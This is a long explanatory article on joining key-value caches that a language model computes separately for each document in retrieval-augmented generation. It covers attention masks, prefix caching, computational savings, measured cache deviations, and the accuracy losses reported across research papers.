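# Concatenating key-value caches computed separately for each document

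## What does it mean to join attention caches that were computed separately?

A large language model usually answers a question about several documents by processing the documents and the question as one long sequence. For every small piece of text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, at each of its layers. The model uses these stored vectors, called the key-value cache or KV cache, to generate every word of its answer. With joined caches, the model instead processes each document alone, and a server keeps the resulting caches. When a question arrives, the server places the relevant caches side by side and runs the model on the question only. This saves a great deal of computation but changes the result, because the cache of a document processed alone contains no information from the documents that would otherwise have preceded it.

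Most of the interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In a RAG system, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, and the system places them before the question in the model's input. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) puts the usual number of passages at 5 to 30. Many of these passages are retrieved again for other users, in other combinations. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company's list of IT staff, which the model needs both to find out who proposed a project at the last all-hands meeting and who graduated from a certain college. Processing the list afresh each time is wasteful. "Document" will mean any piece of text that a model encodes on its own; papers also use chunk, passage,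 block or window.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take an input in which every word is one token:

- Document 1: *Ada Rossi lives in Turin*
- Document 2: *Turin lies on the Po*
- Question: *Which river crosses Ada's town*

The model turns each of the 15 tokens into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Attention is the step within a layer that moves information between tokens; the other steps work on one token at a time. For attention, the layer multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, defines what follows as

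$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of a query and a key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns one token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. Keys work rather like addresses, and values like the contents stored there. A layer does this computation several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own matrices.

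Models that generate text add a causal mask, which sets the weight of every later token to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Turin*, at position 5, can therefore draw on *Ada* but not on *Po*.

Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once, stores the keys and values of all its tokens, and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. Prefill accounts for almost all of the delay before the first token, which serving engineers track as the time to first token.

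### Why a document's cache depends on what came before it

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer up, they also depend on context. When the model processes the example as one sequence, *Turin* at position 6 attends to all of Document 1 in the first layer, and the result is added to the vector from which the second layer computes its key and value. The cached state of *Turin* in Document 2 can therefore reflect the fact that Ada Rossi lives there. If Document 1 had read *Ada Rossi lives in Milan*, the keys and values of Document 2 would be different above the first layer, even though its text was the same. According to *SemPIC* (2026), a token's cached state also summarises the text that was visible when the model created it.

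Nothing comes before document 1, and the causal mask prevents later text from affecting its keys and values, so its cache is the same whether the model processes it alone or with ten documents after it. This makes prefix caching possible, in which a server stores the cache of an opening stretch of text and reuses it for any later input that begins with exactly the same tokens. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design page for vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs language models, states that the technique does not change model outputs. vLLM identifies each stored block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. The page's example splits a sentence into three blocks, and the last, "laughed in the distance", can be reused only when the same two blocks about a breeze and some children come before it.

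Commercial services offer the same thing. OpenAI requires the entire prefix to match, in its GPT-6.2 models as in earlier ones, and discounts reused tokens by up to 95%. Long conversations benefit at every turn because each new message follows the same history. A RAG system benefits little because only the first retrieved document is at the start of the prompt. If it retrieves ten documents, the server must recompute the other nine whenever the first one changes, and reordering the documents can prevent even the first from matching. Reusing the caches of the other nine anyway makes the computation inexact.

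### The two attention masks

The difference between the two procedures comes down to which tokens each token may attend to. Write $\sigma(t)$ for the part of the input that token $t$ belongs to, either one of the documents $D_1,\dots,D_n$ or the question $Q$, and count the answer as part of $Q$. The ordinary procedure is full prefill, in which token $t$ attends to the set

$$\mathcal{K}^{\text{full}}(t)=\{u : u\le t\}$$

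that is, to itself and everything before it. In separate encoding the set is

$$\mathcal{K}^{\text{sep}}(t)=\begin{cases}\{u\le t : \sigma(u)=\sigma(t)\} & \text{if } t \text{ is in a document}\\ \{u : u\le t\} & \text{if } t \text{ is in } Q\end{cases}$$

A document token attends to itself and the earlier tokens of its own document. A question token attends to all the documents and to the question so far, as in full prefill. *CacheWeave* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines attention this way, and most other papers on the subject use equivalent masks.

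For the example one can count the pairs of tokens that attention connects, including each token with itself:

| Attention | Full prefill | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Within each document | 30 | 30 |
| From Document 2 to Document 1 | 25 | 0 |
| From the question | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 120 | 95 |

Computing the caches separately removes only the cross-document attention in the middle row, but this indirectly affects the bottom row. The question's 65 pairs all remain, but Document 2's keys and values are different from those in full prefill. Any connection between Ada and the Po must now be made among the question and answer tokens.

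A researcher can run a model over the whole input in one pass with the second mask and get the same result as a joined cache, as long as the positions match. Studies of the effects of separate encoding therefore often use no stored cache. When caches are stored, a document cached at positions 1 to 5 may have to be used at positions 6 to 10, and many systems handle this by rotating the stored keys.

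### What the method saves

Prefill is slow on long inputs. Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that prefilling 4,000 tokens on a single A40 GPU took three seconds for a 34-billion-parameter Llama model and six seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Part of that time goes on attention, and the number of attention pairs grows with the square of the length. In full prefill, a context of $N$ tokens has $N(N+1)/2$ pairs. Cut into $P$ equal pieces, it has

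$$P\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{P}\left(\frac{N}{P}+1\right)=\frac{N}{2}\left(\frac{N}{P}+1\right)$$

which for long pieces is close to $1/P$ of the full count. With 32,000 tokens in ten pieces, 512 million pairs become 51 million. The number $P$ is the parallel degree.

This saving needs no storage, but it is smaller in practice than the fraction suggests. Gim, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Prompt Cache* that self-attention over $n$ tokens takes roughly $6nd^2+4n^2d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of a token's vector. The first term counts the operations for multiplying by the learned matrices, which splitting the context does not reduce. The second term exceeds the first only when $n$ is greater than $1.5d$, or about 6,000 tokens for vectors of length 4,096.

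Storing the caches removes both terms for every document the model has already processed, which accounts for most of the practical gain. Ma and colleagues timed a model on a 50-token question preceded by increasing amounts of retrieved text. With 512 tokens in all, the time to first token fell from 50 to 26 milliseconds. At 32,000 tokens, it fell from 3,638 to 45 milliseconds, a cut of 98.7%. These are best-case figures, because the caches of all the passages were already in memory and Ma and colleagues don't count the resources needed to keep them there. They also report 99.8% fewer arithmetic operations at 32,000 tokens, but their operation counts rise in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so the figure is little more than the share of tokens that no longer need processing. The counts seem to omit the question's attention to the documents, which grows with the length of the context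 and probably explains why the delay still rises from 26 to 45 milliseconds.

### From more passages to cheaper serving

Researchers first encoded documents separately so that a model could use more of them. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, a method designed to let a model draw on up to a hundred retrieved passages for one answer. A transformer encoder processed each passage separately, together with its title and the question, and a decoder then attended to all the encodings at once to generate the answer. The encoder's computation therefore grew linearly with the number of passages instead of quadratically. Izacard and Grave trained their models, which had 220 and 770 million parameters, to work this way from the start. Because each passage was encoded with the question, a server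 could not have computed the encodings before it received the question.

In December 2022, two papers applied the idea to ordinary decoder-only language models without training them further. Both worked around the limit of the context window, the longest input a model can take, which was then commonly about 2,000 tokens. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) filled several windows side by side, usually three, and let the task tokens at the end attend to all of them. Every window used the same position numbers, so no position fell outside the range the model was trained on. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) aimed to fit in more worked examples, from which a model can pick up a task. It encoded up to a thousand examples in separate groups. For $N$ examples in $M$ groups, the paper puts the computation at the order of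 $N^2/M$ instead of $N^2$. It also scaled up the attention that the test input pays to its own tokens, which so many examples would otherwise outweigh.

Prompt Cache, by Gim and colleagues at Yale and Google, used the same mask to make serving text that recurs across requests faster and cheaper, which required storing the caches. A developer first writes a schema, which lists the reusable pieces of text, or modules, in a small markup language. The system assigns each module its own range of positions, computes its keys and values in isolation and stores them. A request then names the modules it needs and adds new text. In one of their examples, a request for travel advice uses a module for a trip plan, with a blank for the number of days, and a module about Miami, then adds a line asking about surf spots. The model computes new keys and values only for the number of days and the added line.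 Modules that a request leaves out create gaps in the position numbering, but Gim and colleagues found that the models they tried could operate with such gaps. They described the approximation as limiting the attention window to each module, and suggested that it might sometimes help by filtering out irrelevant text.

Prompt Cache fixes each module's position in a schema, but retrieved documents can appear in any order. Two lines of work in 2024 addressed this harder case and the missing cross-document attention. CacheBlend (Yao et al.) uses selective recomputation, which joins the stored caches and then recomputes the entries of a small share of tokens, typically under 15%, with attention to the earlier documents. Block-Attention (Ma et al.) instead trains the model on the second mask. *EPIC* (2024) described a general scheme called position-independent caching, by analogy with building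 software. A compile step encodes each document on its own, and a link step joins the caches for a request and repairs some of the entries. EPIC repairs only the entries for the first few tokens of each document, which tend to receive far more attention than their content warrants.

By late 2026 there were many methods, and *DARIC* (2026) still divides them into those that fine-tune the model and those that recompute part of the cache. The newer training methods are often more selective about what they train. Pan and colleagues describe *SemPIC* as adapting how the model encodes documents into caches, and *ATTUNER* (2026) as adapting how the question uses fixed caches. *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds an encoder to a decoder-only model, which partly restores the layout of Fusion-in-Decoder. *CacheWeave* combines fine-tuning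 and recomputation by training the model first and then a selector that picks the tokens to recompute.

Memory use has also become a concern. If a server must keep a separate copy of a document for each of $D$ positions, a store with room for $C$ copies can hold only about $C/D$ documents. *LazyAttention* (2026) avoids this by storing keys without positions and adding the positions during attention. Cache reuse has also extended to more kinds of material. *VLCache* (2025) reuses the caches of images, and Pan and colleagues consider coding agents that return to the same source files and tool outputs during a task.

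Earlier studies of position-independent caching mainly evaluated relatively small models and inputs made of many short segments, according to *KV-Repurpose* (2026), which tests the reuse of long documents on a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The 2022 experiments included models with 176 and 178 billion parameters, but those models were of an older generation and were tested mostly with worked examples rather than retrieved documents.

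## What does a model compute from a joined cache, and why does it work at all?

When a question token attends to a joined cache, each attention head does the same calculation as in full prefill, but with different keys and values. This calculation splits exactly into one part per document, which makes it easier to see what can go wrong.

### A weighted average over documents

Take a single head and let $q$ be the query of a question token. Its score with token $j$ is $s_j=q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. For each document $b$, define

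$$Z_b=\sum_{j\in b}e^{s_j},\qquad a_b=\frac{1}{Z_b}\sum_{j\in b}e^{s_j}v_j$$

Here $a_b$ is the output the head would produce if document $b$ were the only text in the cache, and $Z_b$ is the sum of that document's exponentiated scores. Over the whole cache the head produces

$$\frac{\sum_b\sum_{j\in b}e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_c Z_c}=\sum_b w_b\,a_b,\qquad w_b=\frac{Z_b}{\sum_c Z_c}$$

because the inner sum on the left is just $Z_ba_b$. The output is therefore a weighted average of the outputs for the separate documents, and a document's weight is its share of the summed exponentiated scores. The question's own tokens count as one more block.

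Suppose Document 1 has two tokens with exponentiated scores 5 and 1 and values 10 and 4, using single numbers for simplicity. Its exponentiated scores sum to 6, and its output is $(50+4)/6=9$. Document 2 has exponentiated scores 1 and 1 and values 2 and 4, so its sum is 2 and its output is 3. Each document's weight is its share of the total sum, $6/8=0.75$ for Document 1 and $2/8=0.25$ for Document 2, so the head produces $0.75\times 9+0.25\times 3=7.5$. Taking the weighted average of all four values at once gives the same result, $60/8=7.5$.

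*Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (Okoshi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to replace a long prompt with a table of stored pairs $(a_b, Z_b)$. For a given query, the pair contains everything the head needs from the block. Serving software also uses the identity. *FlashInfer* (2025) describes a merge operation that combines such pairs in any order, so a system can compute attention over a long cache in pieces.

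The identity holds for any keys and values, including those from full prefill, so it introduces no approximation. It applies only within a single head of a single layer. The head's output changes the question token's vector, and the next layer computes a new query from that vector. So from the second layer up, the query that a head compares with Document 1's keys already depends on Document 2. Averaging the predictions made from each document separately would combine the documents only at the end.

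The weights can be wrong even when every $a_b$ is right. Adding the same amount to all of a document's scores leaves $a_b$ unchanged but multiplies $Z_b$. If every score in Document 2 rose by 0.69, $Z_2$ would double to 4 and the document's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. The head's output would then fall from 7.5 to 6.6.

There is evidence that the weights shift in practice. In *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) added up the question's attention to each document across heads, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. With joined caches, the document just before the question received the most attention in 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The document containing the answer received the most in at most 12.5%, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% by chance. With full-prefill caches, this measure and a refined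 version of it identified the right document more often in 20 of 24 comparisons, and in up to 89.3% of questions. A total over heads is a crude measure, since a few heads could attend to the right document while the rest attend elsewhere, but the results suggest that a joined cache makes it harder for the model to single out the document it needs.

### What stays exact and where the differences begin

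The first document's keys and values are exact at every layer, as in prefix caching. For later documents, only the first layer's keys and values are exact, apart from position.

The first layer's output is where the two procedures diverge, and the identity gives the size of the gap. Take a token in a later document. Let $o^{\text{own}}$ be its attention output over its own document and any shared instructions at the start of the prompt, and $o^{\text{cross}}$ its output over the earlier documents. If $\alpha$ is the share of its attention that goes to the earlier documents, then

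$$o^{\text{full}}=(1-\alpha)\,o^{\text{own}}+\alpha\,o^{\text{cross}}$$

Separate encoding leaves only $o^{\text{own}}$, so the difference is $\alpha(o^{\text{cross}}-o^{\text{own}})$. With the numbers above, the token's own document has a sum of 6 and an output of 9, and the preceding document has a sum of 2 and an output of 3. The token's output is then 7.5 in full prefill and 9 with separate encoding. The difference is small if the token attends little to earlier documents, or if $o^{\text{cross}}$ is close to $o^{\text{own}}$.

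Peng and colleagues prove this formula with an additional term for position. They encode each document directly after the instructions, which puts its tokens closer to the instructions than they would be in the full prompt. They measured the position term and the term for missing attention in the first layer, with about 30 documents per prompt. On average, 17% to 24% of the attention from tokens in the second document went to the first document. For the last document, the share going to earlier documents was 34% to 62%. The position term was 0.31 to 0.63 times as large as the term for missing attention, and the two partly cancelled.

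In the first layer, even the last of 30 documents directs between 38% and 66% of its attention to itself and the instructions, and separate encoding preserves nearly all of that attention.

From the second layer up, the stored keys and values also differ from those full prefill would compute. Later layers add to the difference because a document token still can't attend to earlier documents, and it attends to tokens in its own document whose keys and values already differ. With three or more documents, Document 3 also loses Document 1's indirect influence, since in full prefill it would have attended to a version of Document 2 that already reflected Document 1.

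### How far the two caches are apart

Yao and colleagues introduced two measures for this in 2024. *KV deviation* is the difference between a token's stored keys and values and those that full prefill would give it. For token $j$ at layer $i$,

$$\Delta_{\text{kv}}(i,j)=\left|KV_i[j]-KV_i^{\text{full}}[j]\right|$$

*Attention deviation* measures the effect on the tokens that use the cache. Let $A_i$ be the matrix of attention weights from the last few tokens of the input to the context. Then

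$$\Delta_{\text{attn}}(i)=\left\lVert A_i-A_i^{\text{full}}\right\rVert_2$$

so KV deviation belongs to a single document token, while attention deviation belongs to a whole layer. Later papers use variants of the first measure that square the difference or divide it by the length of the vectors, and their numbers are not comparable with each other.

Yao and colleagues found that about 10% to 15% of tokens had a much higher KV deviation than the rest on Mistral-7B, Yi-34B and Llama-70B, models from 2023 and 2024. Tokens with a high deviation in one layer also tended to have a high deviation in the next. But *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined one question with three models and found that recomputing the best 15% of tokens, chosen with hindsight, would still leave more than half of the KV deviation in the second layer.

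In *CacheRepair*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of the differences between separate and full caches, which they needed to train a small network that corrects joined caches. They compared the two kinds of cache for Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model with 36 layers, on 256 requests from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require two to four linked facts. The requests contained 579,867 document tokens, 545,276 of them in documents after the first. For each layer, and for 16 bands of position within a document, they divided the total squared error by the total squared size of the full-prefill vectors and took the square root. They first removed the position rotation from the keys, so a document's new place in the prompt did not itself count as an error.

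The map has two patterns. Errors are high near the beginning of each document, and they are also high across whole documents in certain middle and upper layers. Wang, Yin and colleagues found both patterns again in two larger models:

| Model | Vectors | First document | First 8 tokens of later documents | Rest of later documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Keys | 0.007 | 0.309 | 0.181 |
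| Qwen2.5-3B | Values | 0.027 | 0.603 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Keys | 0.011 | 0.572 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Values | 0.026 | 0.728 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Keys | 0.011 | 0.552 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Values | 0.026 | 0.713 | 0.391 |

The small errors in the first document, which should be zero, are probably due to rounding. For comparison, replacing the vectors with zeros would give an error of 1, and replacing them with unrelated vectors of the same length would give about 1.4. By this measure, a later document's separate cache already contains most of what full prefill stores about it. However, the measure may make the joined cache look more accurate than it is. If all keys share a large component, an error that is small relative to the whole key can be large relative to the part that distinguishes tokens.

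Values have larger relative errors than keys throughout. Errors at the start of a document are 1.7 to 1.8 times those in the rest of it, for two overlapping reasons. First, the opening tokens have little preceding text in their own document to attend to, so the earlier documents would have made up more of their context. Second, the first token of any text that a model processes alone tends to become an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little content. In full prefill, only the first document starts with such a token.

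*DARIC* measured KV deviation for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B and found that it rises from each document to the next, and also as the same prompt is cut into more pieces, from 1 up to 20. Both trends, and the decline within each document, appeared in question answering, coding, retrieval and summarization tasks. They fit the first-layer measurements, in which tokens in later documents would have attended more to earlier documents.

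It is less clear how the error develops over the layers. Wang, Xie and colleagues state that KV deviation appears at the second layer and grows with every later layer, but they measure squared differences, which also grow if the vectors get longer. The relative errors in the *CacheRepair* map instead form bands at particular layers.

The differences are substantial by the time the model answers. Wang, Yin and colleagues also compared the attention output at the last question token under the two procedures, and found a relative error of 0.598 for Qwen2.5-3B. This is well above the errors in most of the stored keys and values, perhaps because the question's queries drift too. The researchers then had the model predict each word of the full-prefill answer in turn. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions was 1.731, which means that a typical word from the full-prefill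 distribution was less than a fifth as likely with the joined cache.

But a smaller KV deviation does not always mean a better answer. Peng and colleagues took a joined cache and replaced only the entries of the document containing the answer. In one version they inserted that document's entries from full prefill, which have no deviation. In another they recomputed the document on top of the separately encoded documents before it, which left its entries at a median relative distance of 0.23 to 0.30 from full prefill. The recomputed version preserved more correct answers in all seven combinations of model and dataset they tried, by 13 to 38 percentage points. Their explanation is that a document's entries need to match the rest of the cache, and entries from full prefill reflect a version of the earlier documents that the joined cache does not contain.

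### How two facts can still meet

What a joined cache lacks can also be described in terms of the routes that information can take:

```
Full prefill                       Joined cache

Document 1 ---> Document 2         Document 1      Document 2
     |               |                  |               |
     +--> Question <-+                  +--> Question <-+
             |                                  |
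             v                                  v
           Answer                             Answer
```

In full prefill, information from Document 1 can reach the question directly or through Document 2. In a joined cache only the direct route remains. (Answer tokens can also attend to the documents directly in both cases.)

The difference matters for the question about the river in Ada's town. In full prefill, once the representation of *Turin* in Document 2 includes the fact that Ada lives there, *Po* can receive that fact by attending to *Turin* in a later layer. The key of *Po* may then reflect a connection to Ada, and a question token with a query for Ada's river could attend to *Po* in one step.

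In a joined cache, the key of *Po* can reflect Turin but not Ada. The model can still reach the answer in two steps, because a question token attends to the documents again in every layer. In a lower layer, the question token's query matches *Turin* in Document 1, whose key reflects Ada, and the head adds the value of *Turin* to the question token's vector. A higher layer computes a new query from that vector, which can match *Po* in Document 2 because the query and the key both reflect Turin. Separate encoding preserves the links within each document that these steps need.

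*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports that a model trained on chains of two facts in its input learned a "sequential query" mechanism. In the first layer, the model connects the two names within each fact. In the second, the question token attends to the intermediate name and copies it. In the third, it uses that name to find the answer. A chain of $k$ facts takes $k+1$ layers. The model tended to learn this mechanism even though one with fewer layers is possible in theory. If each fact were in its own document, these steps would not seem to need attention between documents.

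*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found a similar order for chains of up to four facts, such as the instructor of someone's teacher's advisor. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors could recover all the intermediate people only at the last token before the answer. The model worked through the links in order from its lower layers to its higher ones. This shows that a model can follow a chain at a single token, but it is weak evidence about how a model would do so with a cache, because this model had learned the facts in training instead of reading them in documents.

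The main constraint is the order of the layers, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones while a token is processed. If the heads that look up a town's river are in layer 10, but the question token's representation doesn't identify the town until layer 20, those heads can't use it. The constraint is looser when a model writes out intermediate steps. Once it has generated the word *Turin*, that word enters the first layer as a new token, and every layer can then be used to look up the river.

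The route through Document 2 also takes several layers, so a joined cache does not obviously require a deeper model. The difficulty more likely comes from training. A model trained with full prefill may have learned to prepare some connections while processing the documents, and it has had no reason to learn to compensate when they are missing.

Failures also occur where no such chain is needed. Yao and colleagues give the example of a question about how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo, with one document on each player. The model answered correctly with full prefill but rambled with the joined cache. The question tokens could attend to both goal counts in the cache, so the answer was still reachable without attention between the documents, whose absence Yao and colleagues blame for the failure. Something else must have gone wrong in how the model used the cached information,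 such as the weights it gave to the two documents.

### Why separately computed caches are compatible

Why joined caches work as often as they do also needs explaining. The weighted average makes sense only if a score of, say, 3 means about the same in every document, and training does not explicitly ensure this for documents that the model processed separately. In *APE*, Yang, Chen and Chen (2025) looked for an explanation in the geometry of the stored vectors, mostly in models from 2024.

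Yang and colleagues began with the first token of each text. The causal mask lets this token attend only to itself, so the same token always gets the same key. They found that different first tokens also had keys pointing in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.9 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Measured layer by layer, it was near 1 for the Llama models outside the first layer, but only 0.8 to 0.9 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

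They then measured the cosine between the first key and the keys of later tokens. It was negative and, after about ten tokens, nearly constant. Key lengths rose slowly with position and varied little between texts, and value lengths were almost constant after the first few tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that keys from different documents have similar directions and lengths, which makes them comparable, and that values are similar enough to combine in one sum.

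The measurements support a weaker claim about the keys. If two vectors each have cosine $c$ with a common axis, their cosine with each other is

$$c^2+(1-c^2)\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the parts of them perpendicular to the axis. For $c=-0.3$, to take an arbitrary value, this can be anything from $-0.82$ to 1. The keys of later tokens therefore share a component along the direction of the first key, but may point in very different directions otherwise. They would have to, if attention is to tell one token from another.

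The shared component may be enough to make the separately computed caches compatible. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so this component adds an amount that depends on the query but is nearly the same for every token in every document. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the rest of each key, which can reflect content, determines which tokens get attention. If one document's keys had a different shared component, all its scores would shift together, which would change the document's weight as the 0.69 did in the earlier example.

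To test whether the alignment matters, Yang and colleagues rotated the keys of first tokens in Llama-3-8B, by increasing angles around random axes. They measured the effect on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on more than one passage. With full prefill, performance held at every angle. With separately encoded documents, they tried two versions:

- When they used the same axis for all documents, so that the first keys turned together, performance deteriorated beyond 150 degrees.
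- When they used a separate axis for each document, so that the first keys turned away from each other, it began to break down at 90 degrees.

Between 90 and 150 degrees, the model still worked when the first keys had turned together, but not when they had turned apart. The researchers changed nothing else between the two versions, so this is good evidence that agreement among the first keys contributes to success for that model and dataset, rather than merely accompanying it.

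The rotation test is weaker evidence for the larger explanation because it left the keys of all later tokens unchanged, and those tokens carry nearly all the content. Rotating every key in a document would test more directly whether the documents need a common geometry. The keys also seem to agree more closely than the model needs. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and the model broke down only with much larger rotations.

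The weighted average also suggests a simpler explanation of the result. First tokens draw a lot of attention, so they make up a large part of each $Z_b$. Turning them all in the same way would change every document's sum by a similar factor and roughly preserve the balance between documents, whereas turning each differently would give some documents more weight for reasons unrelated to the question. If so, the test shows that documents need comparable attention sinks, but not how comparable the rest of their keys must be.

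There is also a less geometrical reason to expect the caches to be compatible. The same model computes them all with the same matrices, and a document on its own is an ordinary input, so each entry in a joined cache is one the model could have produced and used in normal operation. Only the combination is new, because the context contains several openings and the entries for later documents were computed without the earlier ones.

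Yang and colleagues found that the regularity fails in two places. The first few tokens of a text have unusual keys and values and get unusually high scores, and a joined cache contains such tokens once per document. Scores also rise steeply for the tokens closest to the query. In full prefill, only the end of the last document is that close, but when all documents use the same position numbers, as in *APE*, the end of every document is that close. The question's attention then spreads more evenly over the documents than it would in full prefill. *APE* therefore sharpens the attention, in addition to giving all documents a shared opening.

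## How much quality does an unmodified model lose?

Reported losses range from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. An unmodified model keeps its original weights and reads the joined cache without repair, although most researchers rotate the stored keys to their new positions. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of conditions. It cuts texts into 2 to 64 pieces and compares each result with full prefill of the same text.

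### From two pieces to 64

The main model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, was tested on four kinds of task. In language modelling, it predicted the last 1,000 tokens of a text from separately encoded pieces of the preceding text. The score is perplexity, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. In classification, the model had to label a new example using labelled examples in the context. Question answering used retrieved passages from four datasets. In synthetic recall, the model had to find values hidden in a long context. For the last two tasks, an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected string.

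With about 8,000 tokens in all, the results were:

| Pieces | Perplexity (lower is better) | Classification (%) | Question answering (%) | Synthetic recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full prefill) | 5.35 | 66.00 | 60.25 | 99.50 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 63.60 | 59.50 | 94.81 |
| 4 | 6.16 | 57.20 | 50.75 | 81.56 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.40 | 48.75 | 41.00 |
| 16 | 7.97 | 34.00 | 41.75 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 9.24 | 17.40 | 39.25 | 0.00 |
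| 64 | 10.46 | 10.80 | 33.00 | 0.00 |

Splitting the context in two barely reduces performance on any task. With 16 pieces, the question-answering score is 31% lower than with full prefill, and recall fails almost completely. The rise in perplexity from 5.35 to 7.97 means that the geometric mean probability the model gave the actual next token fell by about a third. Zhang and colleagues link the decline to attention that spreads too widely over the context.

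The number of pieces predicts the loss better for some tasks than for others. The experiments also covered contexts of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, so we can compare runs with 4, 8 and 16 pieces of about 1,000 tokens each. Across these runs, classification stays at 64% to 67% of its full-prefill accuracy, while recall drops from 79% to 41% to 2%. Classification seems to depend mainly on how many examples the model processes together, and recall on how many pieces attention is divided among.

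In language modelling, a longer context lowered perplexity with full prefill and with up to four pieces. With eight pieces it made almost no difference, and with 64, perplexity rose from 9.35 at 4,000 tokens to 13.18 at 16,000. The joined cache probably interfered with the model's predictions, because they should have stayed about as good if the model had merely failed to benefit from the added text.

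Two other models from 2024 showed a similar decline. With 8,000 tokens in 16 pieces, question-answering accuracy fell from 55.25% to 34% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and from 66% to 39.75% for Qwen2-7B, and both scored below 1% on recall. The models differed more at the extreme of 16,000 tokens in 64 pieces, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 26.75% of the questions correctly, Qwen2-7B 25.5%, and Mistral-7B only 2.25%.

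### Other measurements

As a baseline for their training method, Ma and colleagues report that Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, falls from 66.1% to 49.9% on four question-answering benchmarks when its caches are concatenated. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the 49.9% to a second version, which they had first trained on retrieval data with ordinary attention. That version averaged 71.3% with full prefill, so the loss is 16 or 21 points, depending on which description is right.

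In slides for a conference talk, Ma and colleagues report a larger fall, from 66.1% to 42.5%. In the paper's results, 42.5% is the average for Prompt Cache applied to the version trained on retrieval data. The matching baseline is 71.3%, so the loss is 29 points. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to how Prompt Cache handles positions, so this figure isn't a reliable measure of the loss from separate encoding alone.

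In *APE*, Yang and colleagues report that the performance of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, fell by an average of 4.9% on three question-answering datasets and a summarization task. It fell by an average of 49.0% on school mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, each encoded separately.

Newer models can also lose quality. In November 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, fell from 80.0 to 2.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They corrected the positions, gave each prompt between 2 and 20 passages and up to 18,000 tokens, and used another language model to judge the answers. The result is much worse than any question-answering result at a comparable number of pieces in the 2024 sweep.

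### Baselines that make the loss look smaller

The 4.9% average in the *APE* experiments understates the loss from separate encoding, because the two methods were given different text. When an input was too long for Llama-2's context window, Yang and colleagues cut out the middle of it for full prefill. Separate encoding let the model use the full documents, which gave it 2 to 10 times as much context. The average therefore combines a loss from separate encoding with a gain from the extra text.

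The gain from fitting in more text can even exceed the loss from separate encoding. In another comparison from the same paper, over eight tasks, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 25.06 with full prefill of 20 passages of 200 words each and 28.85 with separate encoding of up to 20 passages of 4,000 words. Because the second setup included much more text, its higher score doesn't show that separate encoding itself improves answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate encoding scored 38.44, which is 1.8 points below full prefill of the short passages and 3.8 points below full prefill with the model's whole 128,000-token window, so the choice of baseline roughly doubles the apparent loss.

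Knowledge from training can hide the loss as well. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages as sources, Llama-3-8B answered 22.14% of questions correctly with no documents and 23.28% with five web pages. A procedure that destroyed everything in the documents could thus keep 95% of the accuracy. (The pages did have another benefit, which accuracy does not measure: they reduced the share of false answers from 49% to 29%.)

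A fair measure of the loss needs a score without documents, $S_{\text{none}}$, in addition to the scores for full prefill and the joined cache:

$$L=\frac{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{joined}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

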